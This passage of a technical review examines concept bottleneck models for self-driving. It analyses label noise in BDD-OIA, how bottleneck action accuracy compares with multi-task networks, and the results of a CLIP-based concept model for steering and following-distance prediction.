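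A team could measure agreement without relabelling everything. Having two more workers label 500 clips would take 25,000 answers, about 4% of the original work. But a random sample of that size would contain only three or four clips marked "obstacle: person", so the team would have to add more clips with rare concepts. It should also correct for chance agreement, as measures such as Cohen's kappa do, because two workers who each marked "obstacle: person" at random in 0.72% of clips would agree 98.6% of the time.

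### How errors add up

A model that predicts each concept accurately can still often get at least one wrong in a scene. If it predicts each of 21 concepts with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right in 0.95²¹, or 34%, of scenes. With 99% accuracy, the figure is 81%. Errors tend to occur together, for example in heavy rain, so the actual share of scenes without mistakes is higher than this calculation gives.

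These percentages measure how often the whole explanation is correct, not how often the action is. A wrong value for "solid line on the right" hardly matters at a red light, but an error in a concept with a large weight matters much more. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) added noise to predicted concepts in up to half of cases. Accuracy fell more for a weighted sum, the usual choice for f, than for a method that compares the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class.

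Wrong labels do the most damage to rare concepts. If annotators gave the wrong answer for "obstacle: person" in a random 1% of BDD-OIA's training frames, they would miss about one of the 116 real cases but add 160 false ones. Only 42% of the frames marked as containing a person would then be correct, and an error rate of 5% would reduce that to 12%.

Labelling errors in the test set also distort the scores. A model that correctly reports pedestrians at a red light is marked as giving a false alarm for each pedestrian the annotators left out. If a team corrected only its training labels, its measured concept accuracy could fall.

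### Experiments with wrong labels

The most detailed experiments on wrong concept labels use photographs of birds and other animals, not driving scenes. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label at random with a fixed probability. They used CUB, which has 200 bird species and 112 concepts, and AwA2, which has 50 animal classes and 85 concepts.

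| Concept labels flipped | Birds classified correctly | The same, after correcting every concept | Animals classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on birds by 16.6 points. Average concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4% at the highest noise level, but about 23% of the concepts accounted for most of that drop. At 40% noise, the model predicted these concepts with only 39.6% accuracy and the rest with 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all in this vulnerable group.

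The noise also damaged f. A model trained with 40% of the labels flipped, even when given the true value of every concept, did worse than a model trained on clean labels and given no corrections. For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, the weight on "grey back" had fallen almost to zero, although this had been one of the bird's most informative features. Correcting concepts by hand after training cannot repair such weights.

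At moderate noise levels, correcting the right concepts can improve accuracy substantially. In the model trained with 20% noise, correcting the ten concepts with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while correcting ten random ones raised it only to 62.1%. Nobody can make these corrections in a moving car, but a labelling team could use the same uncertainty scores to decide which concepts to check first.

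People also make mistakes when they correct concepts. Park and colleagues found that models trained on clean labels tolerate a few wrong corrections, while models trained on noisy labels lose much more accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a model that allows for such mistakes. When 20% of the corrections on bird photographs were wrong, the model scored 93.7 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy over a series of corrections, and the other models scored at most 84.0.

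Penaloza and colleagues found a much smaller loss on the same bird dataset with more realistic noise. CUB's annotators had rated how sure they were of each label, from 1 to 4. The team flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on up to 40%. Accuracy fell from 75.3% without added noise to 73.3%. Training may explain part of the contrast with Park and colleagues, because Penaloza and colleagues trained concepts and classes jointly, which allows correct class labels to compensate for wrong concept labels.

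They also propose a different loss for the concepts. During training, the model samples a value for each concept from its own predictions and learns from the label only when the sampled value differs from it. If p is the probability the model gives to the labelled value, the usual loss updates the model in proportion to 1 − p, while the new loss updates it, on average, in proportion to (1 − p)². With this loss, accuracy under the confidence-based noise rose to 79.3%.

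The formula only partly explains why this works. When the model gives a label a 90% probability of being wrong, the strength falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, so the label keeps most of its influence. Weakening the concept loss also resembles using a smaller λ, and some of the gain may come from concept scores that help predict the classes more than they represent the named concepts. However, the new loss also made the concept predictions more accurate under this noise.

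Wrong action labels harm bottlenecks much less than wrong concept labels do. On synthetic boards of digits, *Measuring What Matters* compared models after flipping 30% of the output labels. An ordinary deep network lost about 20 points of accuracy, and a bottleneck with a learned f lost about five. A bottleneck whose f was the known correct rule lost nothing, but no complete rule exists for driving. Park and colleagues likewise found that wrong class labels did little harm compared with wrong concept labels. A driving team that can afford to check only some of its labels should therefore start with the concept labels.

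All these experiments rely mainly on random flips, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* criticises as a simplification because researchers know little about how real labelling errors arise. If fewer than half of the labels are randomly wrong, the correct label is the more common one for any kind of scene, so a large enough dataset can average the errors out. But BDD-OIA's missing pedestrian labels at red lights follow a pattern, and more data labelled the same way would only reinforce it. The model might still choose the right action in most scenes, even though the concept it learned no longer matches its name.

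When annotators are unsure, it is better to leave a label blank than to guess. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compared removing concept labels with corrupting them, at rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, and found that wrong labels did more harm than missing ones because they give the model contradictory information. A team using BDD-OIA could apply this by treating every unmarked "obstacle: person" as unknown when the light is red. That would remove at most 3,766 of the 16,080 training labels for this concept, and g would no longer learn to overlook people at red lights.

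## Accuracy in predicting which manoeuvres are possible

On BDD-OIA, a plain concept bottleneck predicts the four actions less accurately than most models that can also use image features other than the concepts. The bottleneck that Sawada and Nakamura trained in 2022 has a mean F1 of 0.610 and an overall F1 of 0.661. The size of the accuracy gap depends heavily on which model it is compared with.

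| Model | Features behind the action | Concept labels in training | Mean F1 | Overall F1 | Bottleneck's lead (+) or deficit (−) in mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 21 concept scores | yes | 0.610 | 0.661 | |
| ResNet-101 baseline | whole scene, low resolution | yes | 0.392 | 0.601 | +0.218 |
| Multi-task, local branch only | individual objects | yes | 0.574 | 0.605 | +0.036 |
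| Full network, actions only | whole scene and objects | no | 0.632 | 0.675 | −0.022 |
| Multi-task, global branch only | whole scene | yes | 0.679 | 0.704 | −0.069 |
| Full multi-task network, reproduced | whole scene and objects | yes | 0.689 | 0.705 | −0.079 |
| Full multi-task network, as published | whole scene and objects | yes | 0.718 | 0.734 | −0.108 |

Xu and colleagues published all the comparison scores in 2020 except the reproduction, which Jing and colleagues ran in 2022 with the original code. Xu and colleagues' network has two branches that both use features from a frozen Faster R-CNN object detector. The global branch summarises the whole scene. The local branch describes individual objects, and a selector keeps the ten that seem most relevant to the action.

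Sawada and Nakamura's bottleneck is most comparable to the multi-task model with the global branch alone, because they used the same type of detector and largely copied that branch. The bottleneck scores 0.069 lower in mean F1 and 0.043 lower in overall F1. The difference is small for going forward (0.795 against 0.820) and for stopping (0.732 against 0.777). Turns account for three quarters of the loss in mean F1, averaging 0.457 in the bottleneck and 0.560 in the multi-task model. An incomplete concept set would produce this pattern, because turning depends on the position and distance of other vehicles, which BDD-OIA's concepts barely cover. Errors in predicting the concepts could also produce it, because several of the concepts about turning are rare.

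Sawada and Nakamura's own comparison makes the plain bottleneck look better than it is. They describe the row named "Global", with a mean F1 of 0.392, as the simple global module that they also use, but all four scores in it belong to Xu and colleagues' baseline. That baseline was a ResNet-101 network that had learned its features from general photographs. It also worked with images shrunk from 1280 × 720 to 224 × 224 pixels, about a twentieth of the original pixel count, which leaves very little of a distant traffic light. Its F1 for turns is about 0.10. Sawada and Nakamura's real global branch scored 0.679, so the plain bottleneck, at 0.610, is 0.069 behind it rather than 0.218 ahead.

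None of these comparisons isolates how much accuracy is lost by using the bottleneck instead of an end-to-end model. The actions-only network is end-to-end, but it has a local branch, which the bottleneck lacks. A direct comparison would require the global branch trained on actions alone, and that experiment is missing. Its mean F1 would probably be between 0.593, slightly below the bottleneck's score, and 0.679. The lower figure assumes that concept labels add 0.086 to the global branch's score, as they did in the full network, and the higher figure assumes that they add nothing. The 2020 results are therefore compatible with the bottleneck causing anything from a tiny gain to a loss of 0.069.

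A team that already has concept labels could get better action predictions by using them in a multi-task model than in a bottleneck, with no extra labelling.

### What concept labels add to an ordinary network

Xu and colleagues measured the value of the labels by changing λ, the weight of the concept errors in the training loss. At λ = 0 the network learns only from the actions.

| F1 score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
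|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.784 | 0.829 |
| Stop | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.781 |
| Left | 0.419 | 0.504 | 0.562 | 0.630 |
| Right | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.634 |
| Mean of the four actions | 0.632 | 0.672 | 0.686 | 0.718 |
| Overall | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.734 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased overall F1 from 0.675 to 0.734 and improved the F1 score for every action. Setting λ to just 0.01 produced nearly half of the gain in mean F1.

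Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to concept labels showing the causes of an action, which the label "stop" omits. They add that rarer actions should benefit most, because a network with few examples of an action is more likely to learn accidental patterns.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Left and right turns are about equally common in the dataset, but the score rose by 0.211 for left turns and by 0.066 for right turns, not much more than the 0.046 for going forward. Another of the team's experiments suggests that the selector matters. With concept labels and the global branch alone, the F1 for left turns was 0.499. Adding ten random objects didn't change it, but adding the ten objects that the selector picked raised it to 0.630. Scores for the other three actions were nearly the same with random and selected objects. Concept labels may therefore improve the prediction of left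 turns mainly by training the selector to find the relevant objects.

The multi-task network learns better features from the concept labels and can use all of those features to choose the action, while a bottleneck passes on only 21 concept scores. Concept labels can therefore improve a driving model's accuracy, even though forcing the decision through the concepts reduces it.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their own network and found almost no benefit from the labels. The network reached a mean F1 of 0.698 and an overall F1 of 0.713 without concept labels, 0.707 and 0.710 with λ = 1, and 0.709 and 0.715 with λ = 2. Changing a minor setting of the network's attention module moved overall F1 by up to 0.011, more than any change in λ did.

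Two design choices in the newer network may explain the difference. It starts from a model already trained to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, which gives it some of the knowledge that concept labels would add. Its training loss also counts errors on turns double, which directly helps with the rarer actions. If this explanation is right, concept labels were most useful in 2020 because they compensated for weaker features and unbalanced data.

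### How accurate the concepts are

The bottleneck has a mean F1 of 0.292 for concepts, compared with 0.208 for Xu and colleagues' full multi-task network, although the overall scores are close, at 0.412 and 0.422. This suggests that the bottleneck is better at rare concepts.

The reproduction by Jing and colleagues removes that advantage. They ran the original multi-task code and obtained a mean concept F1 of 0.293 and an overall concept F1 of 0.501, while both action scores fell by 0.029. They give no reason for the differences. With these figures, the multi-task network matches the bottleneck on mean concept F1 and clearly exceeds it on overall concept F1.

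The bottleneck can reach 0.610 on actions when its concepts score only 0.292, partly because F1 counts a concept as present only when its score passes a threshold, whereas f can use the score itself. When the light is red, a score of 0.3 for "traffic light is red" counts as a miss, but it still makes f more likely to predict stopping if the usual score is 0.05. Leakage may also contribute, since Sawada and Nakamura used joint training. An independent or sequential bottleneck, with concepts closer to what their names describe, might well have lower action scores than those in the table.

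Even newer models predict rare concepts poorly. The network of Hosseini Azad and colleagues has a mean concept F1 of 0.384, the highest in their comparison. It averages 0.58 on the twelve more common concepts but only 0.12 on the nine that occur in fewer than 900 clips each, and three of those nine score zero. (The team assigns concept names to the label columns in yet another order. In this order, cars are far more common obstacles than riders, and the reasons that permit a turn fall in the rare columns, which fits the totals better than the 2020 names do.) A bottleneck with the same concept predictor would have almost no usable information about nine of its 21 concepts.

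Hosseini Azad and colleagues also tested how much knowing the action helps in predicting the concepts. They trained the part of the network that predicts reasons on its own, with the actions as an additional input. Overall concept F1 was 0.542 with predicted actions and 0.607 with the true actions. One would expect this improvement if the annotators recorded why the car should stop or go, and not simply what was in view. A bottleneck can't use the action in this way, because it has to predict the concepts first.

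For stopping, errors in predicting the concepts seem to be a bigger problem than missing concepts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses a reduced version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and two actions, stop and go. A fixed rule applied to the human concept labels gives the labelled action in 97.1% of cases. Part of this agreement comes from the labelling process, since the annotators chose concepts that explained the action. Still, a bottleneck that reproduced those six labels perfectly would make few mistakes about stopping. Predicting the labels is much harder. The paper's weakly supervised model has a concept F1 of about 0.36 on this task, and on the full set of concepts Andolfi and Giunchiglia found scores of 0.05 to 0.16 for models trained with traffic rules.

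The concepts, however, do not always determine which turns are possible. Sawada and Nakamura show two images in which "obstacle: car" is the only marked concept. The labels for one image allow only stopping, while those for the other also allow left and right turns. A model that predicts from the concepts alone must be wrong about at least one of these images, even if it identifies the concepts correctly. Sawada and Nakamura also found the turns in the second image hard to judge from the frame itself, so some of this error would remain in an end-to-end model.

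### How much the differences can bear

Most of these scores appear to come from single training runs. Sawada and Nakamura trained each bird model three times and reported the spread, but gave only one figure per model for BDD-OIA. With 4,572 test images, sampling alone gives the mean F1 a standard error of roughly 0.005, and variation between training runs adds to that. The multi-task score fell by 0.029 when another team ran the code, so the bottleneck's deficit of 0.022 against the actions-only network could easily be due to chance, though a deficit of 0.069 is less likely to be.

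Changing the image network can change scores by more than any of the gaps between bottlenecks and multi-task models. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced Faster R-CNN with Inception-v3, an image classifier, the mean F1 of their extended bottleneck fell by 0.173. The full multi-task network also has a local branch that the bottleneck lacks, so the gap between them also reflects that difference. Sawada and Nakamura suggest adding local information to improve their action scores.

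Wrong test labels limit the score that any model can reach. If annotators had misjudged left turns in a random 10% of the test images, a model that was always right would have an F1 of about 0.82 for left turns. The same error rate for "forward", which is twice as common, would limit its F1 to 0.91. In one image that Hosseini Azad and colleagues reproduce, a right turn is labelled as possible although snow, a pavement and a person are in the way, so their model loses points for correctly ruling it out. Random labelling errors also shrink the differences between models, so the bottleneck's true loss of accuracy could be somewhat larger than the measured one.

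Mean F1 is more informative here than overall F1. Xu and colleagues trained a version of their network to predict only the action the driver had taken. Its overall F1 was 0.715, close to that of their best model, but it would rarely recognise that the car could turn, with an F1 of only 0.133 for left turns and 0.261 for right turns.

### A test with synthetic streets

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* directly compares a bottleneck with an end-to-end network, with ten runs of each on SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same actions and concepts as BDD-OIA. Mean action F1 was 0.93 for the end-to-end network (standard deviation between runs 0.18) and 0.60 for the bottleneck (standard deviation 0.12).

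The generator picks an action, then picks concepts that imply it, then draws a scene with those concepts. The concept set is complete by construction, so the gap of 0.33 must come from concept errors or from f. Concept errors were likely, because the bottleneck had labels for only nine concepts, on only about 700 examples.

The paper instead attributes the result to f, a single linear layer, being too simple to infer the actions. This can't be the full explanation for every action, because a linear f can express the rule "go if there is a reason to go and no reason to stop" by giving each reason to stop a large negative weight. It would fail at this mainly if the concept scores were unreliable. With so few labels, the result is better evidence about a bottleneck with too little supervision than about bottlenecks in general.

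The end-to-end network also lost its lead in a second test with different traffic rules, where the vehicle was an ambulance that could cross red lights in an emergency. Its score fell to 0.47 and the bottleneck's to 0.45.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest BDD-OIA action scores among these studies come from a model without a bottleneck. In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, the vision-language model GPT-4V describes the last frame of each clip. A second network combines these descriptions with features of the whole scene and of individual objects. It reaches a mean F1 of 0.738 and an overall F1 of 0.750 from the last frame. Using 15 frames raises these scores only slightly, to 0.748 and 0.762, even though the annotators had watched the whole clip.

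The simplest model in the same study is close to the comparator that was missing in 2020. It uses only whole-scene features from a detector trained on the same street images, and it learns from action labels without human concept labels. With 15 frames, it has a mean F1 of 0.689 and an overall F1 of 0.705. The bottleneck's mean F1 is 0.079 lower and its overall F1 is 0.044 lower. The extra frames probably explain only a small part of this difference, judging by their effect on the full model, but the training methods also differ. The bottleneck is therefore more likely to reduce accuracy than to give the tiny gain that was still possible given the 2020 results.

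Adding information about objects to this simple version raised mean F1 to 0.726, while adding GPT-4V's descriptions instead raised it to 0.711. Adding both gave 0.732, and a final step that matched the descriptions to the actions raised it to 0.748. On the newer version of PSI, where people wrote the descriptions, text did better than objects (mean F1 of 0.447 against 0.424). This version has 22,579 two-second clips, and the task is to predict whether the driver should speed up, slow down or keep going at the same speed. Whether language helps may therefore depend on the quality of the descriptions. But in both cases the model also uses scene features to predict the action, so neither result shows how well a car could drive from words alone.

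Vision-language models did worse when they had to choose the actions themselves. Five open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, none fine-tuned on BDD-OIA, had mean F1 scores between 0.241 and 0.558, all below the plain bottleneck's score. These models date from around 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

Multi-task models that predict concepts more accurately have not reliably predicted actions more accurately. Hosseini Azad and colleagues tested their network on nu-AR, a set of 1,502 street images with the same actions and concepts. It predicted concepts much better than Xu and colleagues' network (mean F1 of 0.347 against 0.216) but actions worse (0.718 against 0.738). This is possible because the actions in these networks do not depend on the predicted concepts. Hosseini Azad and colleagues also propose a joint F1, which counts a prediction as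 correct only if both the action and a matching reason are right. Their network's overall joint F1 on BDD-OIA is 0.487. They interpret this as being right for the right reason in 48.73% of cases, but an F1 score is not a share of cases.

The published gap between the plain bottleneck and the best alternatives has not narrowed. The 2026 comparison by Hosseini Azad and colleagues still lists the bottleneck at its 2022 scores of 0.610 and 0.661. The best single-frame mean F1 from 2020 was 0.108 higher than the bottleneck's, and the best from 2025 was 0.128 higher. Much of that difference comes from better image features, which a new bottleneck could also use. Without concept labels, Xu and colleagues' network reached a mean F1 of 0.632, and the 2026 network reached 0.698. A bottleneck built on the newer features would probably score above 0.610, but it is unknown how much of the gap it would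 close.

Research outside driving suggests one way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that bottlenecks often predict less accurately than opaque end-to-end models, and proposes using such a model to help train f. In this technique, called distillation, f learns from the predictions of the opaque model (the teacher) as well as from the correct answers. For a driving scene, the teacher might give "left" a score of 0.6 where the human label is simply "yes", so f also learns that the case is close. The finished model still decides from the concepts alone, so distillation cannot restore information that they leave out.

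*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows how to test the bottleneck more fairly. The task is to predict where an agent is heading from the first part of its path, with the agent's desires and beliefs as the concepts. The study compares a bottleneck model with two models that have no bottleneck. The first has a matching architecture but learns only from the goals, and the second also trains on the bottleneck's concept labels. The bottleneck model was more accurate than the model without concept labels on both standard test sets, and its lead grew as more of the path became visible. But the concept labels also improved the model without a bottleneck, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck's distinctive benefit is that people can intervene on it, not that it is always more accurate.

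The same design would work for BDD-OIA. It would need three models on the same frozen detector: one trained only on actions, one trained on both actions and concepts, and one that predicts actions from concepts alone. Several runs of each would show how much the concept labels improve accuracy and how much the bottleneck reduces it.

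## Accuracy in predicting steering and following distance

Concept bottlenecks have predicted the distance to the car ahead better than they have predicted steering. Most of the evidence comes from one study, and its results vary too much between datasets and settings to give a reliable estimate of how much a bottleneck reduces accuracy.

Predicting steering is a harder test than choosing a manoeuvre because the output is a number. The concept "solid line on the left" helps a model rule out a lane change, but not decide whether to turn the wheel by two degrees or five. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) includes an extreme example, a simulated racing task called CarRacing. Steering can take any value from −1 to 1, but the only concepts are "straight", "left" and "right". A bottleneck that used hard values for these concepts could produce only three steering commands.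 The labels also don't follow the steering from moment to moment, so a car could briefly steer right to correct its line while the concept is still "left".

### From scene descriptions to a steering angle

Echterhoff and colleagues used a much longer list of concepts for the bottleneck they presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in January 2024. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenarios, first in general and then about weather, road users, lane changes, motorways and cities. They added captions from nuScenes, a dataset that self-driving cars recorded in several cities, and removed duplicates by hand. This left 643 descriptions, most of them in the form "a photo of a car driving on a highway".

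Nobody had to label the video frames, because the concept scores come from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with text. One network turns the frame x into a vector, and the other turns the description s into a vector of the same length. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(x, s) = g_image(x) · g_text(s) / (‖g_image(x)‖ ‖g_text(s)‖)

If the vectors had only two numbers each, a frame at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 with the description "a car close ahead" at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.60 with "an empty road" at (1, 0). These scores are not probabilities. "An empty road" can score 0.60 when a car is plainly in view, and no particular score means a description is true. This makes interventions difficult, as with other raw scores, and Echterhoff and colleagues leave them to future work.

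The function f is a Longformer, a transformer built for long sequences, and is far larger than the single linear layer of a standard bottleneck. Its input is one minute of driving (240 frames) on one dataset and 20 seconds (20 frames) on the other. The Longformer compares each frame only with those in a window of eight, which takes about 1,920 comparisons for 240 frames, whereas an ordinary transformer compares each frame with every frame in the sequence, which takes 57,600. A small network then converts the Longformer's summary of the sequence into a steering angle or a distance.

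The whole system processed one 240-frame sequence per second on a workstation graphics card. This is slow for a moving car, which covers about 30 metres in that time at motorway speed.

### Errors on motorways and city streets

The motorway data come from Comma2k19, which Schäfer, Santana and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Commute in Data*. The dataset contains 33 hours of driving by two cars on the same 20 kilometres of road in California, with steering angles and radar readings from the cars' own electronics. Echterhoff and colleagues used about a quarter of it, along with 250 nuScenes scenes.

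For comparison, they kept the Longformer but replaced the concept scores with unnamed features from three image networks (ResNet-18, a vision transformer and CLIP's own image network). They also tested GapFormer, which Sachdeva, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed in *GAPFORMER* to predict the gap a particular driver would keep to the car in front. The table gives the mean absolute errors of models trained to predict one output each.

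| Input features | Comma2k19: steering | Comma2k19: distance | nuScenes: steering | nuScenes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concept scores | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| CLIP image features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-18 and concept scores | 0.37 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 4.80 |
| ResNet features with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

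Distances are in metres. Neither Echterhoff and colleagues nor Schäfer and colleagues state a unit for steering. The Comma2k19 figures are probably degrees of steering-wheel rotation, because an error of 0.70 radians would be 40 degrees, which is implausible on a motorway. The nuScenes figures may use a different unit.

If the unit is degrees, an error of 0.70 is small but not negligible. In a typical car at 108 km/h, holding the wheel 0.70 degrees off for two seconds would shift the car sideways by about half a metre. An error of 0.03 degrees would shift it by about two centimetres. (This assumes that the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel.)

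Echterhoff and colleagues call the bottleneck's performance "competitive". On Comma2k19, the bottleneck has the second-lowest distance error of the six models but the highest steering error, 23 times that of ResNet-18. On nuScenes, it has the third-lowest distance error and the fourth-lowest steering error. GapFormer has lower errors than the bottleneck for both distance and steering on both datasets.

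Some of the models that the bottleneck outperformed had learned very little. When Echterhoff and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 model to predict steering and distance together on nuScenes, its average distance error was 43.8 metres. Because they excluded distances above 70 metres, a model that always predicted 35 metres would have been wrong by at most 35 metres. They acknowledge that models of this type may fail to learn the task on that dataset.

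Training the bottleneck for both outputs together lowered its steering error but raised its distance error on both datasets. On Comma2k19, the steering error fell from 0.70 to 0.36, while the distance error rose from 0.97 to 1.83 metres. On nuScenes, the steering error fell from 1.89 to 0.36, lower than that of any other model in the comparison, while the distance error rose from 4.21 to 6.65 metres. Echterhoff and colleagues see no significant difference between the two kinds of training, which would mean that even the fivefold drop in steering error on nuScenes could be due to chance.

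The test sets are small enough for that to be possible. One is a tenth of 250 scenes, which is 25 scenes or a little over eight minutes of city driving. The Comma2k19 test set is probably about 50 minutes long. Each configuration has a single published error, with no spread over repeated runs. Since all the Comma2k19 video shows the same stretch of road, the models could also have learned its particular bends and bridges.

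The comparison with CLIP's own features is the clearest sign that the errors reflect more than lost information. CLIP describes a frame with a vector of 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers divided by the vector's length. If both models used the same version of CLIP, the data processing inequality guarantees that the best predictor using the CLIP features does at least as well as the best one using the concept scores. Yet the model with CLIP features had eight times the bottleneck's distance error on Comma2k19, a difference that must come from how well each network trained.

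Information loss does not convincingly explain the poor steering result either. There are more concept scores than CLIP features, so f could recover almost everything in the CLIP vector if the descriptions were varied enough. The full set of 643 concepts is therefore hardly a bottleneck compared with the 21 in BDD-OIA. Adding ResNet-18 features to the concept scores raised the distance error on Comma2k19 from 0.97 to 2.43 metres, although extra features should not hurt an ideal predictor.

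Still, words may make steering information harder to use. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) argues that video-language methods fail in driving because language models do not capture position and direction well. "A car in the lane ahead in close proximity" gives a rough distance, but "a winding road" does not indicate which way the next bend goes.

### Past measurements as a second input

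For each frame, the Longformer receives the concept scores and also the history of the car's speed, its steering angle and its distance to the car ahead. These measurements reach the output without passing through any concept, so strictly speaking the model is a concept bottleneck only for the camera image.

The history could make the task much easier. Comma2k19 frames are a quarter of a second apart in these experiments, so if the history runs up to the previous frame, a model could repeat the last known distance. This rule would be wrong by 0.97 metres on average only if the gap grew or shrank at an average of about 14 km/h. Motorway gaps usually change more slowly, although they jump when another car cuts in. The model with CLIP features, with an average error of 7.95 metres, would have done worse than this rule unless gaps typically changed at 114 km/h. Either the networks made poor use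 of the history, or the history contained less than the description of the method suggests.

Sachdeva and colleagues did include a rule that assumes the gap stays at its last value. Over the next ten seconds, the rule's root mean squared error (which gives large misses extra weight) was 5.97 metres on recordings of real cars, compared with 2.93 metres for the best version of GapFormer. On data from a driving simulator, the rule's error was 4.98 metres and GapFormer's was 4.08, only 18% lower. GapFormer starts from the last gap and predicts only the change, which may be a better explanation than its image features for its low distance errors in the later comparison.

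They also removed the car's own speed from GapFormer's inputs, because speed and gap affect each other and a model could infer the gap from the speed. Echterhoff and colleagues keep past speed as an input. All their Longformer models receive the same history, so this does not favour the bottleneck over the others, but it is unclear how much of any prediction comes from the concepts. Running the Longformer on either the history alone or the concept scores alone would show this.

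Steering predictions should also be compared with a simple baseline. Motorway driving is mostly straight, so a model that always predicted zero might have a low average error and still miss every bend. Echterhoff and colleagues found larger errors for sharper steering angles and longer distances, which can't be seen from the averages in the table.

### Why fewer descriptions worked better

Most of the 643 descriptions turned out to be unnecessary. Echterhoff and colleagues drew smaller sets at random and trained the model again.

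| Number of concepts | Comma2k19: steering | Comma2k19: distance | nuScenes: steering | nuScenes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 4.01 |
| 643 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |

With 100 concepts, the bottleneck had lower errors than GapFormer on everything except Comma2k19 steering, where its error of 0.27 was still nine times that of ResNet-18. This is the study's best evidence that a bottleneck can match opaque features. However, the other models' sizes were not tuned in a comparable way, and choosing the bottleneck's size by its test error makes the result look better than it would on new data.

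Echterhoff and colleagues suggest two reasons why fewer concepts helped. Many descriptions are near-duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk". Others depend on details too fine to make out in frames shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, where a sign for a curve looks much like a sign for a steep hill.

Duplicates would explain why dropping most of the list reduces accuracy so little. If ten of the 643 descriptions mention a close car ahead, a random 100 will include at least one of them 82% of the time, and a random 24 only 32% of the time. This fits the large distance error for 24 concepts on Comma2k19, but not the result on nuScenes, where 24 concepts gave less than half the distance error of the full set.

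Another possible explanation is that the content of the descriptions hardly matters. Each similarity score mixes many properties of the image, so the model might be able to infer the distance from 100 scores even if none of the descriptions mentions it. This would be a form of leakage, a known problem with soft concept scores that *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) discusses for bird photographs. A simple test would be to replace the traffic descriptions with 100 descriptions of kitchens. If the errors stayed low, the concepts would be serving as arbitrary measurements of the image, and reading them would not explain the prediction.

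The camera images are unlikely to explain the distance error of only 0.02 metres for 48 concepts on nuScenes. In a frame 224 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, a car 20 metres away is about 14 pixels wide. Moving it two centimetres closer or farther changes its width by about a seventieth of a pixel. The precision could have come from the past distances, or the figure may be a fluke of a small test set. The apparent optimum at 100 concepts could also be partly luck, since there was only one random draw for each size.

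### Human and machine descriptions

Echterhoff and colleagues compared 270 descriptions from GPT-3.5 with 270 from humans. GPT-3.5's descriptions led to about half the error in predicting following distance. The error was 0.89 metres with GPT-3.5's descriptions and 1.77 metres with the human ones on Comma2k19, and 2.02 and 3.93 metres on nuScenes.

The human descriptions, however, are adapted from nuScenes captions, which were written for another purpose. One example, "Wait at intersection, peds on sidewalk, bicycle crossing, jaywalker", combines four facts in one concept. A frame that shows only the bicycle would match it partly, and no one could tell from the score which part matched. GPT-3.5 was instructed to produce traffic scenarios by topic, and its descriptions tend to cover one scene feature each, such as an overpass above a highway. A fairer comparison would give people the same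 instructions. The choice of list also mattered less than the number of concepts, since the distance error on Comma2k19 ranged from 0.22 to 3.48 metres across the random subsets.

Echterhoff and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the concepts matched the video. For 50 short clips from each dataset, the researchers picked the three concepts that appeared most often among the top ten for each frame, and three workers judged how many were correct. By majority vote, at least one of the three concepts was correct in 94% of nuScenes clips and 90% of Comma2k19 clips.

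| Correct concepts out of three | nuScenes | Comma2k19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| One | 30% | 32% |
| Two | 38% | 34% |
| Three | 23% | 19% |

These individual judgements imply that only 58% of the displayed concepts were correct on nuScenes and 52% on Comma2k19. If each concept had a 58% chance of being correct, independently of the others, at least one out of three would be correct 93% of the time. A model could therefore reach the high headline figure while getting about two in five displayed concepts wrong.

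A second check compared the words in the top three concepts with each scene's nuScenes caption and counted 81% of scenes as correctly explained. This test is weak because the concept list includes descriptions adapted from nuScenes captions, and common words such as "car" can match while giving little information about the scene.

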